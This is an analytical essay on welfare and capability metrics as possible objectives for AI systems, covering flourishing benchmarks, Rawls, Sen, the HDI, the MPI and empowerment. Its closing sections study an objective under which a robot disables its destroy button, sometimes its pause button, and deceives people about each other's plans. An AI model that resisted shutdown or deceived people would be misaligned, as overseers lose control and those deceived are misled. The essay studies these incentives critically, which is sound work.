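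The sum also allows profit to compensate for harm. Suppose profit and flourishing are each scored from 0 to 100 and each has a weight of 0.5. A plan with 90 for profit and 40 for flourishing gets a total of 65, while a plan with 60 for profit and 65 for flourishing gets 62.5. If the weights are instead 0.4 for profit and 0.6 for flourishing, the second plan scores higher, with 63 against 60.

Ruan and colleagues define Return on Flourishing, a measure for judging investments, as the change in $F$ divided by the resources spent. Like any ratio, it can favour small projects. A scheme that adds 10 units at a cost of 1 has twice the return of a scheme that adds 100 at a cost of 20. But if only one can go ahead, the second does far more good.

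They don't rely on the return alone. An organisation should normally approve an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

1. The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
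5. No feasible alternative does better.

In one example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The project doesn't pass automatically, and the company has to redesign it, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through pay.

An AI system trained only to maximise $R$ would not apply these safeguards. If designers build them in, the system maximises $R$ within limits, and much of the moral judgement lies in how "threshold" and "unacceptable" are defined. The fourth condition also favours leaving things as they are, because a project that helps on some dimensions and harms others will often fail under weights that someone could reasonably choose.

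Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their work is at an early stage, and that nobody has calibrated the weights or run a field trial. They want their measure to serve as a decision aid, with the public helping to set the weights and thresholds, and say it is not a "ready-made universal reward function". This use is sensible, but more modest than putting $F$ directly into an AI system's reward.

### Scoring AI models on flourishing

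The Flourishing AI Benchmark tests the advice that language models give, not how that advice affects people's lives. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 models. They added faith and spirituality to VanderWeele's six domains of flourishing, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. They justified the addition with research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, and with the importance of faith in many people's lives. Gloo, a technology company that serves faith organisations, directed the research.

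A model gets three scores on each dimension: one for factual questions, one for advice on that dimension, and one for answers to other questions that touch on it. Other language models grade the advice. The benchmark combines the three scores with a geometric mean, then combines the seven dimensions in the same way:

$$S = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_7)^{1/7}$$

This is the Nash product applied to parts of a life instead of people, so raising a low score increases the total more than raising a high one by the same amount. OpenAI's o3 came first with an overall score of 72, with dimension scores including 88 on finance, 87 on character and 43 on faith. One more point on faith would have raised its overall score about twice as much as one more point on finance. Without the faith dimension, it would have scored 78.

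The models averaged 60 overall and 35 on faith. On faith, o3 scored 74 for facts, 43 for advice about faith and 25 for answers to other questions, which suggests that the low faith scores don't come mainly from ignorance of religion. To raise its score, o3 would have to say more about faith when users ask about subjects such as money or health, and many users would not consider that an improvement.

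*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which graded 20 models on the same 807 questions under two sets of criteria, one general and one Christian. The average score was 78 under the general criteria and 61 under the Christian ones. The difference was much larger for faith (79 and 48) than for health (80 and 75). In one example, a user asks how to forgive a friend. An answer that presents forgiveness as good for the user's own healing does well on the general criteria, while the Christian criteria favour one that cites scripture and suggests prayer.

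Some drop in scores was likely, because the Christian criteria include requirements that the general ones don't. But the models' ranking also changed. Grok 4 tied for first place with 85 under the general criteria but scored 63 under the Christian ones, where a Qwen3 model led with 70. Both sets of criteria cover the same seven dimensions, so people can agree on the dimensions and still disagree about what counts as doing well on them.

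### From shared domains to shared weights

Ruan and colleagues defend VanderWeele's six domains on the grounds that global studies have shown that nearly every person and culture values them. The Global Flourishing Study is weaker evidence for this claim than they suggest, because people rate how well they are doing in each domain for its index, not how much the domain matters to them. The defence also doesn't cover the planetary and spiritual dimensions that Ruan and colleagues added. VanderWeele and colleagues say that agreement on spiritual well-being is harder to reach across the world's religions.

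Almost everyone plausibly wants health, good relationships and enough money, but people can still disagree about which of two societies is doing better. VanderWeele and colleagues report their index with and without its two questions about financial security. India scores 7.43 and Sweden 7.04 without those questions, while India scores 6.87 and Sweden 7.10 with them. These scores imply that India averages about 4.1 on the financial questions and Sweden about 7.4. India therefore ranks higher only if financial security gets less than about 10% of the weight. Weighting the six domains equally, which is also a choice, gives it 17%.

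If people agree only on which domains matter, they can justify ranking one outcome above another only when it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. An AI system could use such comparisons to approve a vaccine that improves health and makes no other domain worse, but not to choose between the three programmes.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let people decide such questions for themselves. They define positive alignment as developing AI systems that remain safe and actively support flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose. They worry that a system with its own fixed idea of well-being would become paternalistic and push people towards a narrow set of values. Someone could instead ask an assistant to help them study more or spend more time with friends, and change the goal later.

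A system that divides a budget among people must still compare those who weigh the domains of life differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both score 9 on relationships and 3 on finances. Ann puts 80% of the weight on relationships, so her life scores 7.8. Ben puts 80% on finances, so his scores 4.2. A system that gives priority to the worse off will help Ben, although their circumstances are identical. That may be right, if Ben's life really is going worse by his own standards. But Ann may care less about money only because she has learned to live without it, and anyone who understood the rule could get more help by claiming to care most about whatever they lack.

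## Measuring access to resources and opportunities

The system in that example gives Ann and Ben different scores only because its scores depend on what they care about. If it recorded what each has or can do instead, their scores would be equal and neither could gain by claiming different priorities. Health, money and legal rights are useful for almost any plan of life, so an AI system could try to supply them and let each person choose their own plan. Philosophers have proposed several versions of this idea, which differ in what the system should count.

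### Four proposals

John Rawls proposed counting primary goods, the things that any rational person would want whatever else they want. Sen quotes his list in *Equality of What?* (1979): rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and "the social bases of self-respect". For Rawls, no economic gain can justify giving up equal basic liberties, and inequalities in the other goods are acceptable only if they benefit those who have least. He thought that people would agree to this if they had to choose principles without knowing their place in society. His index doesn't include satisfaction, so someone who needs champagne to be as happy as others are with beer gets no extra income.

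In 1981 Ronald Dworkin proposed equality of resources. He imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells, until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. People pay more for things that many others want. The auction doesn't help someone who is born blind, so Dworkin added an imaginary insurance market in which people buy cover without knowing their own risk. Suppose one person in 20 goes blind, and the average person would buy cover that pays \$10,000. A \$500 tax on each person would then fund that payment to every blind person. *Essays on Responsibility Sensitive Egalitarianism* describes the goal as a distribution that is "ambition sensitive, but endowment insensitive".

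Sen proposed counting capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be. His early examples were moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs and taking part in community life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed the idea into a theory of what governments owe their citizens.

G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 for equal access to advantage, which covers both resources and welfare. Miller, in *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*, quotes Cohen's aim of eliminating disadvantage "for which the sufferer cannot be held responsible". In one of Cohen's cases, a man has a claim to expensive painkillers because he suffers severe pain after moving his arms, even though he can move them well. In another, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Cohen would help Paul if Paul couldn't have avoided having this taste, while Dworkin would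 not.

The table shows who would receive extra help if everyone had the same income and rights.

| | Contented wheelchair user | Man in pain | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary goods | No | No | No |
| Resources | If people would insure against it | If people would insure against it | No |
| Capabilities | Yes | If avoiding pain is on the list | Not if he can afford other hobbies |
| Access to advantage | Yes | Yes | If he couldn't help his taste |

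Cohen's measure covers the most cases, but an AI system using it would have to investigate how people came by their tastes, which would be intrusive and often guesswork. Programming a priority for the worst off seems to be easier than deciding who they are. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science. Its tables list two algorithms for maximin, the rule of helping the worst-off person, but none for egalitarianism, for which they list Cohen, Dworkin and Sen as sources.

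### Individual goods and communal lives

In 1973 Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz each argued that primary goods suit some lives better than others. Extra money and options are more useful to someone who wants to build a career than to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a particular kind of community, because the second person needs other people to live the same way. Schwartz's example is a socialist who believes that wealth beyond a modest amount is bad for people. More income would raise this person's score on a measure of primary goods without improving their life as they see it.

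Rawls replied that churches and orchestras need income and wealth just as individuals do, and that people can give away what they don't want. He also accepted that no society has room for every way of life.

This reply works well for a monastery, whose members can pool their money, but less well for a village that depends on nearly everyone taking part. Suppose an AI system has \$100,000 to spend on 100 herders, and can either give them \$1,000 each or buy a shared pasture that nobody may sell. If the metric is personal income, the system pays out the cash. Designers could correct this by counting each herder's share of the pasture. But cash also makes it easier to leave, and if a third of the herders go, the rest may be unable to keep the pasture running. In that case, giving everyone the same goods makes one way of life harder to continue.

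### The same goods, different abilities

Sen objects that people need different amounts of the same goods to achieve the same things, because of differences in health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. He accuses Rawls of "fetishism" for valuing goods apart from what they do for people. Measuring satisfaction would not solve the problem, since a disabled man may be content and still need help to move about.

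London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write the relationship between goods and abilities as

$$\vec{b}_i = f(\vec{x}_i;\, \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i)$$

Here $\vec{x}_i$ is the list of resources available to person $i$, $\vec{s}_i$ describes the society they live in, and $\vec{c}_i$ describes personal characteristics such as physical strength. The function $f$ is a way of using the resources, and $\vec{b}_i$ is what the person then does or is. For example, a two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but becomes less safe as they grow frail. A person's freedom, $Q_i$, is the set of all results they could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them.

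Suppose Ann can cross the city by bus for €3, while Ben uses a wheelchair and needs a taxi that costs €20. If a system splits €120 equally between them, Ann can make 20 journeys and Ben three. If it equalises journeys, each can make about five, but Ben needs €104. If it maximises the total number of journeys, Ann gets all the money and makes 40. Choosing capabilities as the metric therefore doesn't determine how to share them. Sen notes that an index of capabilities could be added up like utility or used to give priority to the worst off.

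Rawls first argued for leaving out disability because such cases distract our moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen answered that ignoring disability for fear of making a mistake guarantees the opposite mistake. Rawls later said that his theory starts with people whose abilities fall within a normal range, and that legislators can deal with illness and disability once they know how common these conditions are and what they cost. That order is reasonable for building a theory, but a health ministry's AI system would have to handle these cases from its first day.

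Rawls's better argument was that anyone can check a person's income, while abilities are hard to observe. A system that measured abilities directly would need detailed information about people's bodies and homes. Designers could avoid collecting some of this information by subtracting unavoidable costs from income, such as the extra €17 Ben pays for each necessary journey.

### Who writes the list

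Measuring capabilities also requires a list of which ones count, since people are able to do countless things and most of them don't matter. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. She argues that a just government must bring everyone up to a threshold in each of them, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

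She responds to the charge of imposing her own values by saying that the items on her list are general, that each country can specify them in its own way, and that the list is open to revision. She also asks governments to ensure that people have each capability, whether or not they use it. For example, someone who is fasting has the same capability for nourishment as someone who eats, but someone who is starving lacks it.

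In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen concludes that explaining human rights in terms of capabilities doesn't require a full list of capabilities. He accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose, but rejects a single permanent list that theorists settle without public discussion. He had already argued in 1979 that the weights given to different capabilities must depend on the society.

An AI system can't work with a list of capabilities that is still under discussion, so developers who follow Sen need a public procedure for choosing and revising one. Nussbaum's thresholds are easier to build into a system, but they don't determine what it should do when the budget is too small to meet all of them. If the system can bring either 1,000 people up to the health threshold or 1,500 up to the education threshold, it still has to weigh health against education.

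### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

Sen also helped design the best-known short list, the Human Development Index (HDI). The economist Mahbub ul Haq wanted a single number that could compete with national income, and persuaded a reluctant Sen to help him. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the index since 1990. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, the world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

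The index covers health, education and income, and UNDP treats each as a stand-in for a group of capabilities. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* set out the calculation. Each indicator becomes a number between 0 and 1:

$$I = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The limits are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 for the years of schooling a child can expect, 0 and 15 for the average years adults have completed, and \$100 and \$75,000 for income per person. Income enters as a logarithm because each extra dollar expands people's capabilities by less than the one before. The education index is the average of the two schooling figures. The HDI is then the geometric mean:

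$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

Here is the result for two invented countries.

| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60 years | 80 years |
| Expected schooling | 9 years | 16.2 years |
| Completed schooling | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| Income per person | \$1,500 | \$50,000 |
| Health index | 0.615 | 0.923 |
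| Education index | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| Income index | 0.409 | 0.939 |
| **HDI** | **0.465** | **0.903** |

Combining income and life expectancy in one score implies a price for a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the HDI the same if life expectancy fell by a year. With income $y$ and life expectancy $L$, the price for small changes is

$$\frac{y \ln(y/100)}{L - 20}$$

This gives about \$100 in the poor country and about \$5,200 in the rich one. The price is 51 times as high in the rich country, although income is only 33 times as high. At an income of \$200 and a life expectancy of 60, the price would be about \$3.50. Above \$75,000, extra income no longer raises the score, so it could not offset any fall in life expectancy.

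In the 1990s, the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that the Human Development Index put a low value on a year of life in poor countries. In 2010 UNDP replaced the ordinary average of the index's three scores with their geometric mean, which lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new index valued an extra year of life at \$0.51 in Zimbabwe, whose recorded income was close to the index's minimum, and at about \$9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore have raised the country's score.

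UNDP had a good reason to replace the ordinary average in the Human Development Index with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores. With an ordinary average, a country that scores 0.9 on two dimensions and 0.1 on the third gets 0.63 and ranks above a country that scores 0.6 on all three. With the geometric mean, the first country gets 0.43 and ranks below the second. Francisco Rodríguez defended the new index on these grounds and said it was wrong even to calculate the trade-offs between dimensions. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that how far one dimension can substitute for another is itself a question about trade-offs.

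Part of the gap in prices comes from the falling value of money, because a dollar adds much less to the score in a rich country. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* reports that the economist Sudhir Anand therefore applies a different test, because he thinks an extra year of life should count the same in rich and poor countries. An ordinary average with the current limits passes, since a year always adds 0.0051 to the score. With the geometric mean, a year adds 0.0050 in the rich country but only 0.0039 in the poor one, because the poor country's other scores are low. This resembles the disability objection to healthy years, since a life counts for less where people are already deprived in other ways.

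Schooling has the opposite problem. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, finds that the index gives an extra year of schooling a value many times its economic return. In the invented poor country, one more year of completed schooling adds as much to the index as about 3.3 more years of life expectancy.

Ravallion prefers one of a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* argues that these indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The trade-offs matter more for an AI system's objective. A government can use the HDI to compare countries without exchanging years of life for income, but a system that maximises it would make that exchange whenever doing so raised the score. In the poor country, it would accept a year's loss of life expectancy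 for \$110 of extra income per person.

The HDI also uses national averages. UNDP publishes a version that lowers each dimension's score to account for inequality, using an inequality aversion parameter of 1. This adjustment reduces Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. UNDP acknowledges that this version can't show whether the same people are sick, unschooled and poor, because the data for each dimension come from different surveys.

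### Weights in the Multidimensional Poverty Index

The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) shows which deprivations occur together, because it records ten kinds of deprivation for each household from a single survey. The two health indicators (undernourishment and a child's death in the past five years) and the two education indicators each have a weight of 1/6. Six indicators of living standards, such as lacking electricity or cooking with wood, each have a weight of 1/18. A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and everyone in a household with a score of at least 1/3 counts as poor. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* counts 1.2 billion poor people in 108 countries, the first increase since the index began in 2010.

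With these weights, a child's death counts as much as three deprivations in living standards. In *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, a piece on Oxfam's blog, Ravallion asks how losing a child can be equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, telephone, bicycle or car. UNDP's worked example includes a household that has lost a child and cooks with wood or a similar fuel. That household scores 22%, so the index doesn't count it as poor.

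The cut-off would also affect which households an AI system helped. In the same example of 20 people, a household of five has a score of 39% and a household of seven has a score of 72%. Suppose the system can provide electricity and clean water to one of them. Helping the household of five would lower its score to 28%, below the cut-off, and the index would fall from 0.450 to 0.353. Helping the household of seven would leave it poor, and the index would fall only to 0.411. A system that minimised the MPI would therefore help the less deprived household, even though it has fewer people.

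Ravallion (2012), in *On Multidimensional Indices of Poverty*, argues for a credible set of separate indices instead of a single one. Separate indices suit a government that wants to inform public debate. An AI system that divides a budget is more like the medic in a triage example from a Center for Global Development article on Ravallion's disagreement with the economist James Foster. The medic has limited time and has to weigh different aspects of health to save as many lives as possible. With separate indices, whoever operates the AI system would have to decide how much weight each one gets.

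### Access to AI

London and Heidari apply the capability approach to the benefits of AI systems. An AI system counts as a resource if someone can obtain it, but it gives them a meaningful benefit only if it helps them advance their own life plan while respecting their basic entitlements. They contrast this with earlier definitions under which a machine assists people whenever it helps them reach a goal, however trivial. They also distinguish assistance from paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination, which can occur even when a system performs its task well.

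London and Heidari reject a single scale for well-being because it implies that any part of someone's life can be traded for any other. In their model, each person has a claim to function above a minimum in several separate areas of life. Developers could use these claims as limits on an objective, though London and Heidari don't intend the model for automated use and expect such use to raise ethical and technical difficulties. The model covers how a system affects each individual, so a developer would still need a rule for allocating access to a scarce system among many people.

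A measure of access to AI could count availability, use or benefit, which this notation helps to separate. Availability concerns the resources $\vec{x}_i$ that people can obtain, and use concerns whether they adopt some way $f$ of using those resources. Benefit depends on whether they can then do or be more of what matters to them.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, launched in 2024, scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. These are conditions for making AI available and useful, but a country can meet them while many of its residents have no access.

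Other measures track how much people use AI. Anthropic's usage index, introduced in 2025, divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 1% of the working-age population and 2% of Claude use scores 2. The score is the same whether that use comes from half the population or from a few software companies. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, so a heavy user counts the same as an occasional one. Neither figure measures whether people are better off.

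Suppose that in one country 90% of people can use an AI assistant and 60% do, but only 15% gain something important from it, perhaps because it works poorly in the local language. In another country, the figures are 70%, 40% and 30%. Availability and use are higher in the first country, but twice as large a share of people benefit in the second. To estimate the share who benefit, researchers would have to decide which gains are important and compare users with similar people who had no access.

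Use can also be a poor guide to opportunity. Someone who could use an AI assistant but prefers not to is like Nussbaum's person who fasts, and an objective that maximised use would count that choice as a loss. London and Heidari mention job seekers who deal with AI video-interview software. A measure of use could also count them as having access to AI, even if they are rejected because of the software's assessment.

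## Objectives that widen people's options without knowing their goals

An objective that records people's options rather than their choices needs a way to count those options, and Sen leaves the list of what to count to public debate. Some AI researchers have tried to do without a list. They count how many different results a person could bring about, whatever the person wants, and give the AI system the objective of increasing that number. This seems unusually impartial because nobody has to decide which goals are worthwhile.

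### Empowerment

The idea began as a theory about animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity that any organism could usefully increase. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, in each case by opening up more possibilities. They called the general quantity empowerment and defined it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its own senses some steps later:

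$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits that $S$ reveals about $A$. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ of action sequences. If four actions lead to four results that the agent can tell apart, its empowerment is 2 bits, because $\log_2 4 = 2$. If two of the four actions have the same result, its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If there are only two actions and each produces the other's result 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits.

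This formula uses random behaviour only for measurement. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that an agent seeking empowerment would not act that way.

Researchers later proposed that AI systems should maximise the empowerment of the people they assist, but people don't care about most of what they could control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. A robot can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to seven switches unrelated to them. With the switches connected, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals connected, the person can reach one of four goals at one of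 three moves, or none of them, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore connects the switches and leaves every goal out of reach.

That example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared rankings by empowerment with rankings by how attainable the goals were, using 50,000 randomly generated situations where every outcome was a possible goal. The correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The two measures agree fairly often when there is nothing irrelevant to control, but real environments contain many things that are irrelevant to people's goals.

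### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable results. Their revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the objective from explicit conditions.

In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world in which someone would have what they want. The AI system, which they call a robot, doesn't know people's actual goals and doesn't try to guess them. It has a list of possible goals, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how each person would act if they had a given goal. Every state must fulfil at least one goal on the list.

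The calculation starts with one person and one goal. Let $s$ be the present state and $s'$ the next one. The person's chance of attaining goal $g$, discounted for delay, is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't and nothing more can happen} \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.9 and the person is certain to attain the goal in two steps, $C$ is 0.81. The chance depends on how the person would really behave, including their mistakes, and not on what a perfect planner could do in their place.

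Several conditions constrain this formula. For example, $C$ may depend only on the probabilities of what happens, must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and must be determined by its possible values one step later. These conditions still allow other formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

The next step combines all of a person's possible goals into individual power, measured in bits:

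$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Neutrality between goals, the most important condition here, requires the score to depend only on how many goals have each value of $C$, not on which goals they are. An independence condition, similar to separability, then makes the score a sum with one term for each goal. Two further conditions restrict each term to a power of $C$ with an exponent above 1. Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score, and scaling every $C$ by the same factor must not change how situations rank. The logarithm comes from requiring power in two unconnected areas of life to add up.

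The exponent $\zeta$ expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, one between outcomes A and B and the other between C and D. With $\zeta = 2$ and no delay, the first person's terms add up to 2, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The second person can achieve each of four outcomes with probability ½, so the terms add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If $\zeta$ were 1, both would have 1 bit.

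### Adding up power across people

Aggregate power combines everyone's bits:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0$$

Suppose each person can attain some number of goals with certainty. With $\xi = 1$, each person adds 1 divided by that number to the sum, so people who can attain few goals dominate it.

| | Ann's power | Ben's power | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has four goals, Ben has one | 2 bits | 0 bits | ¼ + 1 = 1.25 | −0.32 |
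| Each has two goals | 1 bit | 1 bit | ½ + ½ = 1 | **0** |

The equal division scores higher even though the total number of goals falls from five to four. The formula ranks outcomes exactly as the concave sum does when applied to numbers of goals with an inequality aversion of $1 + \xi$, which is 2 when $\xi = 1$.

Anonymity requires $P$ to stay the same if Ann and Ben swap their power, and independence again produces a sum. Heitzig and Potham add "disempowerment focus", a less familiar condition under which an extra person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. Each person's term in the sum must therefore shrink to zero as their power grows without limit. They also require aversion to inequality, which can take either of two forms. The first is the Pigou-Dalton principle, applied to bits. Under the second, some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started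 with equal power. If the ranking must also stay the same when everyone's goals are delayed by the same amount, either form leads to the formula above.

The 2025 paper sets $\xi$ at 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If Ann and Ben have two goals each and Ben loses one, his term rises from ½ to 1. Giving Ann more power can't compensate, because her term starts at ½ and can fall by less than Ben's rises.

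This protection holds only when few enough other people gain. According to a corollary in the 2026 paper, gains to $k$ others who also start with 1 bit can't justify taking away one person's last bit, as long as $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, that covers gains to one other person. If three people have two goals each, the robot can raise $P$ by leaving one of them with a single goal and giving the other two five goals each, because the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

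In a large population, small gains to powerful people can have the same effect. Suppose a million people have 1,000 goals each. Giving each of them one more goal lowers the sum by almost 1, which is twice as much as taking away one person's last choice raises it. Scanlon's case of Jones in the transmitter room has the same structure, with television in place of options. To protect one person's last choice against gains to 1,000 others who start with 1 bit, $\xi$ would have to be about 10. The objective would then give almost absolute priority to whoever has the least power.

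### Power over time and the choice of action

The robot's actions also affect how much power people will have later. Let $P_k$ be aggregate power $k$ steps from now. The robot first adds up a total $D$, which is larger when people have less power, and then turns it into long-term power $L$:

$$D = \sum_{k} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P_k}, \qquad L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big]$$

The factor $\gamma_r$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later moments. The parameter $\eta$ makes the robot averse to inequality over time, and $\rho$ makes it averse to uncertainty. With all the other parameters at 1, an even chance of $P = 2$ or $P = 0$ at a single moment scores 0.68, while $P = 1$ for certain scores 1.

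The conditions at this stage don't determine the robot's attitude to risk or to inequality over time. They also allow formulas that would make it indifferent to both, or make it favour both. Heitzig and Potham chose the attitude they wanted the robot to have.

Having calculated $L$, the robot doesn't simply take the best action. If $Q(a)$ is the long-term power it expects after action $a$, with the same aversion to risk, it chooses $a$ with a probability proportional to

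$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

With $\beta_r = 5$, the robot takes an action that is one bit better 32 times as often as the alternative. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximisation because their formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice them. But with only these two actions to choose from, the robot would still take the worse one about 3% of the time.

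### How such a robot would behave

In the 2025 paper, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid world, and the robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment could not test how the objective divides power between people because the grid had only one person in it.

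Most of the other predictions come from toy models that Heitzig and Potham solve on paper. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The person makes more mistakes when there are more options, so the best number is about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses. This gives 19 options when $\beta_h$ is 3 and $\zeta$ is 2. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

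The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks once and starts again whenever the answers differ, the chance rises to 0.96. Asking twice gives a slightly lower chance than asking once, because of the delay. According to the 2025 paper, however, the robot would ask twice in this case. The robot has a similar reason to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

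Heitzig and Potham then consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each button gives the person another choice, but pressing it takes away the robot's help for a while or for good. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button enabled and disables the destroy button. It disables both if its help is valuable enough and it expects frequent pauses. In their simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button enabled if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven.

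That threshold looks far too high. The calculation in the appendix raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective raises 2 to the power of that number. Under the objective's formula, with $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$, losing 10 bits means losing all but about a thousandth of one's attainable goals. The robot would then disable the pause button if it expected to spend more than about 0.1% of steps paused. If its help added only 3 bits, the threshold would be about 14%. The robot therefore tolerates less pausing as it becomes more useful, which is a serious weakness in an objective intended to make AI systems safer.

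Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other unwelcome incentives but don't analyse them formally. A robot that does research and shares its findings might gain more power than the people it tells, if some of the results are too hard for them to understand. It might also deceive people about each other. Suppose that neighbours will each help to maintain a flood barrier only if they expect the others to help, and that the robot expects most of them to stay at home. If it tells everyone that the others are coming, they may all turn up, and everyone can then attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. They aren't sure that such effects are always undesirable, because they occur only when they raise aggregate power, but this won't persuade people who object to being deceived for their own good.

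### How neutral the count of goals is

The neutrality condition treats all listed goals alike, so the result depends on how the list divides up the world. Suppose Ann can spend Sunday at church or at a shopping centre. If these are her two goals, she has 1 bit of power. If the robot's model distinguishes four shops in the centre, she has five goals and 2.32 bits, although nothing in her life has changed. If the robot then had to close one of the buildings, it would close the church, because that would leave Ann 2 bits and closing the shopping centre would leave her none. If its model instead distinguished four kinds of church service and treated all shopping as one outcome, it would close the shopping centre.

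Klyubin and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2005. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. The researchers counted only differences that the agent itself can sense. A person can sense far more differences than they care about, so this rule doesn't produce a list of meaningful goals.

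Heitzig and Potham accept that the score is distorted if the list contains many variants of some goals and few of others. They suggest an alternative in which every state in the robot's model is a possible goal. This removes the separate list, but the designers must still decide in how much detail the model describes churches and shops. A system that learns its own model could also raise its score by describing the world in a way that makes people look powerful, a risk the paper calls "wishful thinking".

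A perfectly even description would still favour some ways of life. The robot calculates someone's chance of attaining a goal by averaging over all the goals that other people might have. Suppose Ben wants to live in a community that keeps a day of rest. This requires nine neighbours to join in, and each would do so under half of their possible goals. If their goals are independent, his chance is one in 512. With $\zeta = 2$, this goal adds about four millionths as much to his total as a goal he is sure to attain alone. The robot's model of human behaviour can include social norms, which would raise his chance where such a custom already exists. Otherwise the measure favours individual plans over communal ones, as Nagel and Schwartz said primary goods do.

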